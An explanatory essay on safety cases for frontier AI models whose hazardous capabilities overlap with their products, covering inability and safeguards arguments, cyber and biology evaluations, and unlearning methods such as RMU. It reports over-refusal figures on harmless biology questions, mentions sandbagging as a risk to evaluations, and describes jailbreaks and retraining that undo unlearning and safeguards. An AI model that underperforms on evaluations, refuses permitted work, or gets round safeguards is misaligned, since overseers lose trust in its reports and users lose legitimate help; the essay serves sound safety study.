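# Safety arguments when the hazardous capability is also the product

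## What a safety argument is, and why "the model cannot do it" stops working

Suppose a programmer gives an AI model the source code of a web server and asks it to find a flaw that would let an outsider run commands on the machine. The same answer would help the programmer fix the flaw if they maintain the server, or exploit it if they want to break in. It may be impossible to tell from the request which they intend.

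An ability that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is a dual-use capability. The companies that build the most advanced models sell access to them. Before a release, they have to decide why it is safe enough, and they increasingly have to explain their reasoning in public. For several years the usual explanation was that the model was too weak to do serious harm. A developer cannot say that about a skill its customers are paying for once the model is good at it, so it has to argue instead that the safeguards around the model make the release safe enough.

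The problem is most familiar in code and hacking. xAI observed in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that topics that help only attackers are far harder to find in cybersecurity than in biology or chemistry. Biology has the problem too, since a model that can work out why a virus culture failed is useful both to a vaccine laboratory and to someone making a weapon. Persuasion is the least settled case. Google DeepMind lists "harmful manipulation" as a domain of severe risk alongside cyberattacks and weapons, yet much ordinary writing, from advertising to public health campaigns, is meant to change minds.

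### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in the nuclear, petrochemical and transport industries took up the method after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s made them doubt that following design rules was enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, adapted it to advanced AI models and split it into four parts:

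- The objective is what "safe enough" means. Their illustration is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
- The argument is a set of claims that, if true, together imply that the developer has met the objective.
- The evidence is whatever supports those claims, such as test results or expert reviews.
- The scope is the conditions under which all this holds: who can use the model, with which safeguards, and for how long.

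The developer bears the burden of proof. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and test results are not enough to change their minds without an explanation of why those results imply acceptable risk. Critics of the method think it creates false confidence. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works, though most practitioners believe it does.

For misuse, the quantity that matters is uplift, the help a model gives a malicious actor beyond what other sources already give. The amount of uplift depends on the baseline. Anthropic counts help that is "additive" to what people can do without large language models, and Google DeepMind likewise compares against a world without generative AI. The same system would show less uplift if it were compared with a rival's model that is already on sale.

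Developers account for uplift in their policies by setting capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it if it can give significant help with such weapons to people who have only a basic scientific education.

### The inability argument, premise by premise

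An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, even when pushed. The most explicit version comes from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute. Their template covers cyberattacks and ignores safeguards altogether: the claim is that the bare model poses no unacceptable risk. Stripped of its diagrams, it comes to roughly this:

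1. These risk models include the easiest ways in which the system could enable unacceptable harm.
2. A system that fails these proxy tasks could not enable that harm.
3. The evaluation settings bring out what a real attacker could get from the system.
4. The system failed the proxy tasks.

Goemans and colleagues build each risk model from an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The system "cannot uplift" this attacker if, even with its help, they perform below the level of the next tier up, a "Cybersecurity Apprentice". Developers need to test only the least demanding risk models, because a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The list of risk models may still be incomplete, partly because governments keep some attack methods secret. For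 new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan to take the system offline, but they note that developers have strong commercial reasons not to carry out that plan.

Testers cannot let a model attack a real power station, so they need proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. It suggests Cybench, a public set of 40 such challenges, as one possible source. A model's failure is informative only if the challenges resemble the real work and the pass mark separates novices from apprentices. Setting that mark properly requires experiments on how people at each level perform with only an internet search to help them.

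The evaluation can be automatic, with the model working alone as an agent, or an uplift experiment, in which human volunteers attempt the task with the model's help. Automatic evaluations matter because an attacker with some skill could build an agent around the model that does better than the attacker would by chatting with it. In either case, the testers have to draw out everything the model can do by giving it tools, trying many prompts and training it further on examples, until more effort no longer improves the results. They also have to rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

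This premise has looked the weakest in practice. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, cites a set of cyber tests on which Meta reported a success rate of 5 per cent. Other researchers repeated the tests with better technique and got 100 per cent. On Stein-Perlman's account, the model was not dangerous, but Meta's grounds for saying so were worthless. There is also a limit to what any tester can achieve. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably outdo amateur attackers but may not match a state with specialist staff and money. Goemans and colleagues add that a state may have private collections of software flaws that it can use to train a model.

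### What a passing score does to the argument

Better testing can repair the premises about method. It cannot repair the fourth, which is simply false once the model passes.

Failing the tests was a reason to think the model harmless, but passing them does not show that it is dangerous. xAI makes this point about its own results, and Google DeepMind describes the knowledge in its multiple-choice weapons questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. High scores do, however, remove the developer's reason for saying that its model won't cause a catastrophe. Because the developer bears the burden of proof, this safety argument then fails.

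Cybench scores show how quickly this can happen. xAI reported in August 2025 that Grok 4 solved 43 per cent of the challenges without guidance. According to *Section 3*, a web walk-through of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 89 per cent, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 100 per cent. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges, so its figures are not strictly comparable with xAI's. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about its best models.

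A developer can use a harder test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points to ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which still separate strong models from one another. But a harder test supports the inability argument only if the model fails it, and only if failing a test that hard still implies that a novice would get no useful help from the model. Epoch AI interprets the newer results as showing that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code.

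Before models clearly passed the tests, their scores were already high, but developers kept concluding that the models lacked the hazardous capability. In spring 2025 OpenAI judged that its o3 model fell just short of its biology threshold. As Stein-Perlman points out, o3 had matched or beaten the human expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its mind. The tests may have overstated how useful the model would be in a laboratory. That position is reasonable, but it needs its own evidence, such as an uplift experiment with a justified pass mark.

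### What a safeguards argument has to prove

In a safeguards argument, the developer concedes that the model could do the dangerous thing but argues that the measures around it prevent misuse. Goemans and colleagues call this "control". The developer has to show that the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the safeguards are applied, is acceptable. How much risk is acceptable depends partly on the model's benefits, a judgement that Goemans and colleagues deliberately left out of their template.

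The new argument has more to cover because an attacker can misuse the model through the developer's own service, or steal its weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) and run a copy with the safeguards removed. The developer therefore has to secure the computers that hold the weights as well as the service.

The argument also has to account for attackers who learn. Unlike a capability test, which measures what a model can do on a fixed task, a test of safeguards measures how well they hold up against people who look for ways around them and share what they find. Attackers usually use jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Developers most fear universal jailbreaks, which work across most forbidden requests. When Anthropic tested the filters for Claude Opus 4, its paid testers and bounty hunters found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. The company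 fixed those, said it expected more, and set a target of reinforcing the filters against each new one within days to weeks.

So the evidence goes out of date. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a "living document" that should be revised when, for example, someone finds a new jailbreak. If the case assumes that the model refuses harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should keep measuring that rate after release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and keep discovering more once it is in use, so an AI system never has a fixed design the way a certified aircraft does.

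Inability arguments also weaken over time, as users find better tools and prompts. Buhl and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for a year of such improvement. This weakening is mostly gradual, whereas a universal jailbreak can defeat a safeguard in an afternoon. In 2024 they expected inability arguments to stop working in the long run. They warned that there were no well-established methods for supporting the alternatives, and that the stakes would be higher by the time anyone had to rely on those alternatives.

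### The turn of 2025

The change came within months, in biology. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published in May, explained that the company was releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated the company's new agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way in August.

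Google DeepMind and xAI took similar steps that August. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached an early-warning level for CBRN uplift. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored at least 60 per cent on a practical virology test, where human experts average 22 per cent, and said it had added filters for biological and chemical weapons requests across its products.

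None of these companies said that its model was definitely dangerous. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" and was acting as a precaution. It reasoned that each model had been only a little better than the last, but that enough small improvements would eventually take one over the threshold, and that the tests gave only a lower bound on ability. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised this willingness to act without proof as an example for other developers, but left open whether the safeguards would prevent misuse.

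Stein-Perlman's late-August post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, describes how companies' safety claims had come to depend on their safeguards working. Stein-Perlman judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their filters were robust, though not a full safety case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about how its safeguards worked or how well they worked. xAI had not explained what its "filters" were, and Grok 4 still answered direct requests about synthesising sarin, a nerve agent. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that xAI might have made its filters narrow on purpose.

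The harsher criticism was about theft of the model weights. Anthropic's standard did not cover theft by many insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. OpenAI did not say which kinds of attacker it could keep out. Google DeepMind's claim was credible, but Stein-Perlman thought the level of security it described was too low to stop criminal groups. Stein-Perlman called xAI's claim to be secure against any motivated attacker short of a state "very implausible".

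Much of this is a complaint about disclosure, and a company can have good safeguards without disclosing them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of a filter helps people evade it. But Google DeepMind based its release on what it called "an internal safety case", which outsiders cannot check without seeing it. Allowing independent checks is much of the reason for writing a safety case down.

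That summer, the same companies still based their safety arguments about hacking on what their models could not do. OpenAI reported that no model had broken into its simulated retailer's network without being given part of the solution. xAI judged Grok 4 to be well below a human professional at carrying out an attack from start to finish, so it added no special filter. Google DeepMind's model had triggered the early warning for cyber uplift, but the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

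OpenAI held that position for about half a year. It wrote that a later coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was still below "High" in cybersecurity but that models would probably reach that threshold soon. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing and repairing software, and for the first time treated a launch as "High" in cybersecurity, because it "cannot rule out" that the model reaches the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards OpenAI named were safety training, automated monitoring, enforcement informed by threat intelligence, and "trusted access" for the more advanced capabilities.

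## When a useful capability and a dangerous one are the same capability

The simplest safeguard, removing the dangerous part of a model and selling the rest, works only if the hazard is separable, meaning that a developer can remove it and leave the legitimate tasks intact. A recipe for a nerve agent is probably separable, since hardly any customer needs it, but the ability to find flaws in software probably isn't, because that is what the customer is buying.

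How far a dangerous capability can be separated from a useful one depends on whose tasks we consider. Removing virology from a model would make it nearly useless to a vaccine laboratory, though an accountant would lose nothing.

### Facts, skills and intentions

The phrase "dangerous capability" runs together three things that call for different treatment: facts, skills and intentions.

A fact is something a person can write down and pass on, such as where to obtain a live pathogen or which line of a program contains an unpatched flaw. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help people get around unjust rules, offers a useful test of whether knowledge is "independently dangerous", which is whether someone could take it from the answer and use it to do harm in a completely different setting. A developer can try to remove such a fact by excluding it from the training data,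 or can withhold it by having the model refuse.

A skill is the ability to work something out, such as where unfamiliar code will break or why a cell culture died. A developer can withhold a skill by refusing requests that call on it, but removing it is much harder because legitimate tasks use it too. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that checking that a patch works shares foundations with automated attacks on unknown flaws, and that modelling vaccine candidates shares methods with making a virus spread more easily. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) adds that the harmful and harmless sides of such a field have the same vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so keyword rules and crude edits to the model's internals can't separate them. Both papers propose their own remedies, which is an incentive to stress the difficulty, but attempts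 to edit a skill out of a model do tend to damage related skills.

Intentions belong to users, not to the model, so a developer cannot remove or withhold them and can only infer them from what users write, do and can prove about themselves. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for context-dependent unlearning, gives the example of a request to explain how to bypass firewalls. It puts the request under the neutral label "computer networks" because people also ask harmless questions about the same subject.

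*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how it took only hours to turn a drug-discovery model into one that listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some of them known agents. The change reversed the model's objective from minimising toxicity to maximising it. Both uses relied on the model's ability to predict toxicity, so removing that ability would also have made the model useless for avoiding poisonous drugs.

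### Code: one finding, two uses

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above "High". A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

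While working on the new set, Astra found two flaws unknown to the maintainers and used them as part of an attack. OpenAI then began reporting both to the maintainers.

Finding those flaws was both a step in an attack and the first step in fixing them. The episode was benign because OpenAI was running the test and chose where to send the result.

In tests led by human experts, Astra went well beyond finding flaws to exploiting them. It broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine as soon as the browser opened a prepared file. It also chained several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. Defenders don't obviously need all of these abilities, but a developer who allowed a model to find flaws and not exploit them would withhold something useful. A working exploit is the best proof that a reported flaw is real, and defenders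 have been short of such proof.

The evidence for this comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has given vetted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview since April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the company and its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

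Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where outsiders can follow some of what happens after it finds a flaw. By Anthropic's May update, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real and 62.4 per cent as high or critical. The model also built an exploit for wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that show that a banking website is genuine.

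Repairs have not kept up with findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, notes that Anthropic's public figures listed 37,966 findings in November but marked only 217 as fixed. The maintainer of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had received 45 reports. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the maintainer had reviewed 34 of them and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German reply to VulnCheck, objects that only the open-source work is visible from outside, so the count omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch.

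That objection is fair. The number of fixes is a poor measure of how well the model finds flaws, though a better one of how long defenders take to benefit. Poireault quotes Anthropic as saying it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". A report that came with a working exploit would have spared curl's maintainer much of the checking. Writing exploits is the part of the skill that looks most like attacking, but overworked defenders could use it too, and a developer who removed it would make their bottleneck worse.

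Until users install a patch, a list of flaws is at least as useful to an attacker as to a defender. The software industry therefore keeps a new flaw secret, by convention for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner. Glasswing was stricter at first, requiring partners to keep their findings inside the programme. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) describes a later rule change that let partners tell regulators, maintainers and the public under responsible-disclosure rules. Withholding facts in this way works because a particular flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has patched it, but the skill that found the flaw can still be used to find others.

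### Biology: a harmless virus as a warning sign

An evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic published in June 2026 complicates the idea that biology is the easier case, where some knowledge seems useful only to attackers. Mythos 5 has the same underlying weights as Claude Fable 5, the version Anthropic sells to the public with more safeguards.

Adeno-associated viruses (AAVs) do not cause disease. Gene therapists use them to deliver therapeutic DNA, which they pack inside the virus's protein shell. Researchers alter the shell to make it work better, but an alteration can stop it from assembling.

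Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the test, which used 1,000 unpublished shell sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Each sequence had a short insertion, and the model had to give the probability that it would assemble into a working shell. It had the unaltered sequence to compare against, but no labelled examples from the test set, no internet access and only one chance to submit its answers. Anthropic scored the model on how reliably it ranked working shells above failures.

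The baseline was ESM-2, a protein language model, which learns patterns from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns them from text. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in three setups: reasoning unaided, using ESM-2 as a tool, and training its own protein model on public data. Mythos 5 had the highest median score of the models tested in every setup, and it beat ESM-2 by reasoning alone. Some of the public data came from a different type of AAV and could be misleading. Earlier Claude models did worse with the public data than they did by reasoning alone, and worse than ESM-2 did by itself. Mythos 5's scores held steady, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement.

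Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it had not explicitly trained the model for this task. It saw promise in the result because predicting assembly is a simple but important step in developing gene therapies, and a hazard because the same ability "in the wrong hands, could enable the design of dangerous viruses". The task itself was not dangerous, since the virus is harmless and the candidate shells were for treating patients, so screening for forbidden facts would not have flagged it.

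The result is weaker than the announcement suggests. The announcement refers to "sophisticated models dedicated to protein tasks", but the system card's baseline is a "naive" application of one such model, ESM-2, which every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 had already beaten. The test included no human comparison. Shell assembly is also the simplest trait to predict here, and Anthropic calls the test a "necessary but insufficient" indicator. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* places prediction at the start of a long series of distinct technical achievements, followed by designing a working protein, building a viable organism, and finally producing one with hazardous properties.

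Anthropic's stronger evidence also came from benign work. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all the specialist teams, and expert graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams is a very small sample, and because none worked without the model, the time saved is the graders' guess. Anthropic still called the exercise its strongest single sign that the model was nearing the threshold for helping to develop novel weapons, although it concluded that Mythos 5 fell short. A crop-protection exercise can help judge a weapons risk only if both draw on the same skill.

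Ordinary medical research often requires working with hazardous material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Removing those steps as too dangerous would mean losing the vaccine and the drug. Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors know this and disguise dangerous tasks as routine research.

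### The case that most of the danger is in a few facts

Many biosecurity researchers think this picture is too gloomy. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, argue that only a "tiny fraction" of biological information could lead to catastrophe, and that developers can fence it off while leaving nearly all of biology open. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and had 15 experts write 542 test questions in three sets:

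- Catastrophe avoidance (249 questions) covers such things as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, or evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Developers should keep this material out of training data and refuse it to general users.
- Biomedical dual-use research (149 questions) covers general methods for engineering viruses, measuring how much of a pathogen is present and growing it through successive generations. Verified scientists should have access.
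- Related biology (144 questions) covers harmless topics, including some that sit close to the dangerous ones. Models should always answer.

Marshall and colleagues put the questions to 52 models. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5 per cent of the questions in the two riskier sets to refusing 73.5 per cent, while its answers to the harmless ones barely changed. If dangerous and harmless questions were impossible to separate, its answers to the harmless ones should have suffered more. The losses were greater for the strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused 96.4 per cent of the risky questions but answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless ones. Its mistakes clustered in the topics closest to the boundary between the two. These results show that a developer can train a model to withhold answers to many questions based on their content, which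 is easier than removing the underlying knowledge from the model.

The argument is strongest for specific agents. Very few people need a chatbot to tell them how to obtain a particular dangerous pathogen, and other work in biology can continue without the answer. There is some agreement about which cases these are. Of the 398 risky questions, all 52 models consistently refused only ten. Nine were in the catastrophe set, and the other concerned a pathogen or toxin on the official lists of regulated agents.

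The argument for sorting questions by content weakens as the hazard moves from facts towards general research skill. Marshall and colleagues do not claim that content can settle whether to answer the questions in their middle set, so they would open those questions to verified scientists. A request to predict whether a harmless virus's shell will assemble would not look dangerous on any of these lists.

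Anthropic has both widened and narrowed its restrictions on biology requests. It had long blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, it was "no longer certain" that this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. In August it narrowed the filter, which in its tests cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework had proved fairly easy to separate from the rest. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. The filter now roughly separates everyday biology from professional biology, even though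 most professional biologists have no harmful intent.

### When the answer is not in the text

Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to try to break into its network, and a criminal gang is also trying to break in. If both ask a model for the same next step in the same words, a filter that checks only the request has to treat them alike.

Let *p* be the share of people sending a given request who are malicious, *H* the harm from helping one of them, and *B* the benefit of helping an honest sender. Allowing the request causes an average harm of *pH*, and blocking it loses an average benefit of (1 − *p*)*B*. The filter can block the request when the harm is larger and allow it otherwise. A better filter can also sort requests more finely into those that are nearly always innocent and those that almost never are. But when honest and malicious people send identical text, even the best filter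 will make some errors. If good use differs from bad in being authorised, the filter can't tell them apart from the text alone. Asking users to explain themselves helps only a little, since an attacker can write a cover story.

Developers have started to act on information from outside the text. The Hacker News reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 50 hacking tasks under different levels of permission. For an ordinary user, Anthropic's safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With permission for defensive work, they blocked 46. With permission for authorised attacks on a client's systems, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Information about a user can also lead to more refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra explains that the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged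 as potentially high risk.

Permission is still only a proxy for intent, because a licensed tester can attack a client and a thief can log in with the tester's account.

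## Removing the capability: unlearning, filtered training data and detachable modules

Removing a hazardous capability outright is attractive because the developer no longer has to recognise harmful requests or check who sent them. A stolen login is of little use if the model can't do the dangerous task for anyone, and a jailbreak that defeats the model's refusals can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. The developer can then return to the inability argument, having deliberately made the model unable to do the task.

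Removing the capability works only if the knowledge is gone, not just harder to reach. The removal also has to last when someone trains the model further or supplies the missing material. And it has to preserve the model's useful abilities, because a developer could make any model safe by making it bad at everything.

Developers can try to remove a hazardous capability before, during or after training. Unlearning changes a finished model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. Data filtering leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A newer approach steers hazardous knowledge during training into parts of the network that the developer can later detach.

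### How unlearning works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offered a way to measure hazardous knowledge and a way to remove it. The team could not publish a test made of weapons instructions, so experts wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on closely related material in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. As with developers' own tests, a low score is better evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous.

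The removal method that came out of this work is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As a language model reads, each layer of the network turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers use to work out what comes next. RMU spoils these numbers when the text is hazardous and protects them when it is not. Following the description in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the procedure is roughly this:

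1. The developer gathers a "forget" set of hazardous text and a "retain" set of ordinary text, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model.
2. They choose a layer and draw a random direction *u*, a vector of length one. They also choose a number *c* that sets how far to push. Both stay fixed from then on.
3. They run the forget text through the model and adjust its weights so that the activations at that layer move towards *c*·*u*.
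4. They run the retain text through the model and the frozen copy, and adjust the model's weights so that its activations stay close to the copy's.

Training does the last two steps together by minimising a single loss:

*L* = mean over forget text of ‖*h*(*x*) − *c*·*u*‖² + *α* × mean over retain text of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

Here *h*(*x*) is the activation in the model under training, *h*₀(*x*) is the activation in the frozen copy, and the double bars denote the distance between two vectors. The forget term is small when all hazardous text produces the same meaningless activation, which leaves the later layers without useful input. The retain term is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as before. The number *α* sets the weight on preserving the old behaviour relative to disrupting the hazardous kind. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*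 (2026) describes a variant, Adaptive RMU, that scales *c* to the size of the activations on the forget text instead of fixing it in advance.

Li and colleagues reported that their method cut scores on the hazardous questions while mostly preserving general ability, and that neither adversarial prompts nor simple probes of the activations recovered the knowledge. They intended it for companies that serve models from their own computers and could apply unlearning just before doing so. They warned that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge "may harm defenders as much as attackers". For such dual-use fields, they suggested serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users.

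### Whether the knowledge has gone

That loss rewards only making the activations at one layer useless, so training can minimize it without deleting the facts stored in the model's weights.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly. If unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the model's weights should differ only by random variation in training from those of a model that had learned 1949 and then gone through the same unlearning. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer should be zero.

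To test whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights, researchers used sets of facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all of them, retrained it on some, and asked about the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the facts it left out, so if those facts came back, they must have been in the weights all along.

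For knowledge from the model's original training, retraining recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, whether the method was RMU or either of the other two tested. The researchers counted only versions that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on the knowledge they were meant to keep, which are the versions a company might want to sell. Facts taught to the model shortly before unlearning were harder to recover, so tests that teach a model something and then make it unlearn it may overstate how well the method works.

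Łucki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. According to *ConceptGuard*, they found that an attacker can largely undo RMU by training the model further or removing certain directions from its activations.

A company that keeps its weights private can stop most users from retraining the model, so these results matter less to it. But Deeb and Roger also point to work in which hand-written jailbreaks got hazardous information out of an RMU-treated model that had resisted many automated attacks. If a clever prompt can retrieve the knowledge, unlearning is another safeguard that has to hold. It may still be useful, but it doesn't support an inability argument.

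### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Early tests of unlearning checked whether the model still did well on general subjects, which is an easy standard to meet if the removal mostly affects specialists in the field of the removed knowledge. *ConceptGuard* sets a harder standard, with 2,583 pairs of examples across 68 concepts. Each pair contains a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept. Kale and Harris, who built it, trained models on both kinds of answer and then tried to make them unlearn the harmful kind.

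The main measure, contextual separation, is a helpfulness score on the harmless requests minus a harmfulness score on the harmful ones. Another language model gives both scores. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, RMU had the best separation of the four unlearning methods, at 0.31. A version of Llama trained only on the harmless answers reached 0.62. It was less harmful than the RMU version (0.05 against 0.21) and more helpful (0.67 against 0.52).

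Gradient ascent, a cruder method that trains a model to get worse at predicting harmful text, lowered harmfulness to 0.08 but also lowered helpfulness to 0.22. Ordinary refusal training beat all four unlearning methods, with a separation of 0.43. That comparison is a little unfair, since the refusal-trained model was trained on similar requests and nobody tested whether it had lost the capability.

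RMU did improve with model size, its separation rising from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53 on Qwen models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Unlearning may therefore damage larger models less than these averages suggest. It is harder for a developer to predict which subjects will be damaged, because automation was among the best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model and among the worst for all four on Llama. The benchmark also leaves out catastrophic hazards, so its results are more relevant to fraud and disinformation than to pathogens.

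*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (October 2026) tries to prevent the damage by restricting how the weights can change. The method runs harmless questions from the same field through the model, records which directions the activations take, and then allows only weight changes that have no effect along those directions. In the edited layers, activations from the harmless questions occupied only about 8 per cent of the available dimensions, which seems to leave plenty of room to remove the hazardous capability.

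On Qwen3.5-4B, the method cut the share of harmful requests that the model complied with from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on matched harmless questions. On Gemma-3-4B it also kept full accuracy on the harmless questions, but compliance with harmful requests fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 per cent. A second version of the method, which edits the weights directly without training, lowered Gemma's score on the hazardous cybersecurity questions from 41.1 to 39.1 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent. This version preserved useful knowledge largely because it removed so little of the hazardous knowledge.

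The Qwen result also weakened when a single harmless scientific demonstration preceded a harmful request. The unlearned model then complied 15.8 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent. Both versions of the method resisted 100 steps of retraining, while a standard approach lost half its effect within 30. A hundred steps is a short test, though, and all the models had between 3 and 4 billion parameters.

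### Leaving the material out from the start

In *ConceptGuard*, the model that was never trained on the harmful answers performed best. Doing the same for a whole language model means filtering an enormous body of text and training from scratch, which Deeb and Roger (2024) dismissed as impractical. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed that at least the filtering takes little compute.

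Researchers at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built a filter with two stages. The first stage checks each document against a list of terms taken from papers related to biological threats. More than 90 per cent of documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look and are kept. The second stage runs the rest through a small classifier to determine which to discard. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document the list flags, about 8 per cent of the total.

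O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). One was trained on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. The team wanted to test the models on the biology questions from WMDP, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that added test, and as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

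The filtered models also held up well to retraining. After O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on biothreat-related text, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, they still had substantially less biothreat knowledge than the unfiltered model. The safeguards the team added to finished models for comparison failed more than ten times sooner. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles activations on harmful text, much as RMU does. It quickly stopped working even when the team retrained the model on harmless encyclopaedia articles, which did not affect the filtered models.

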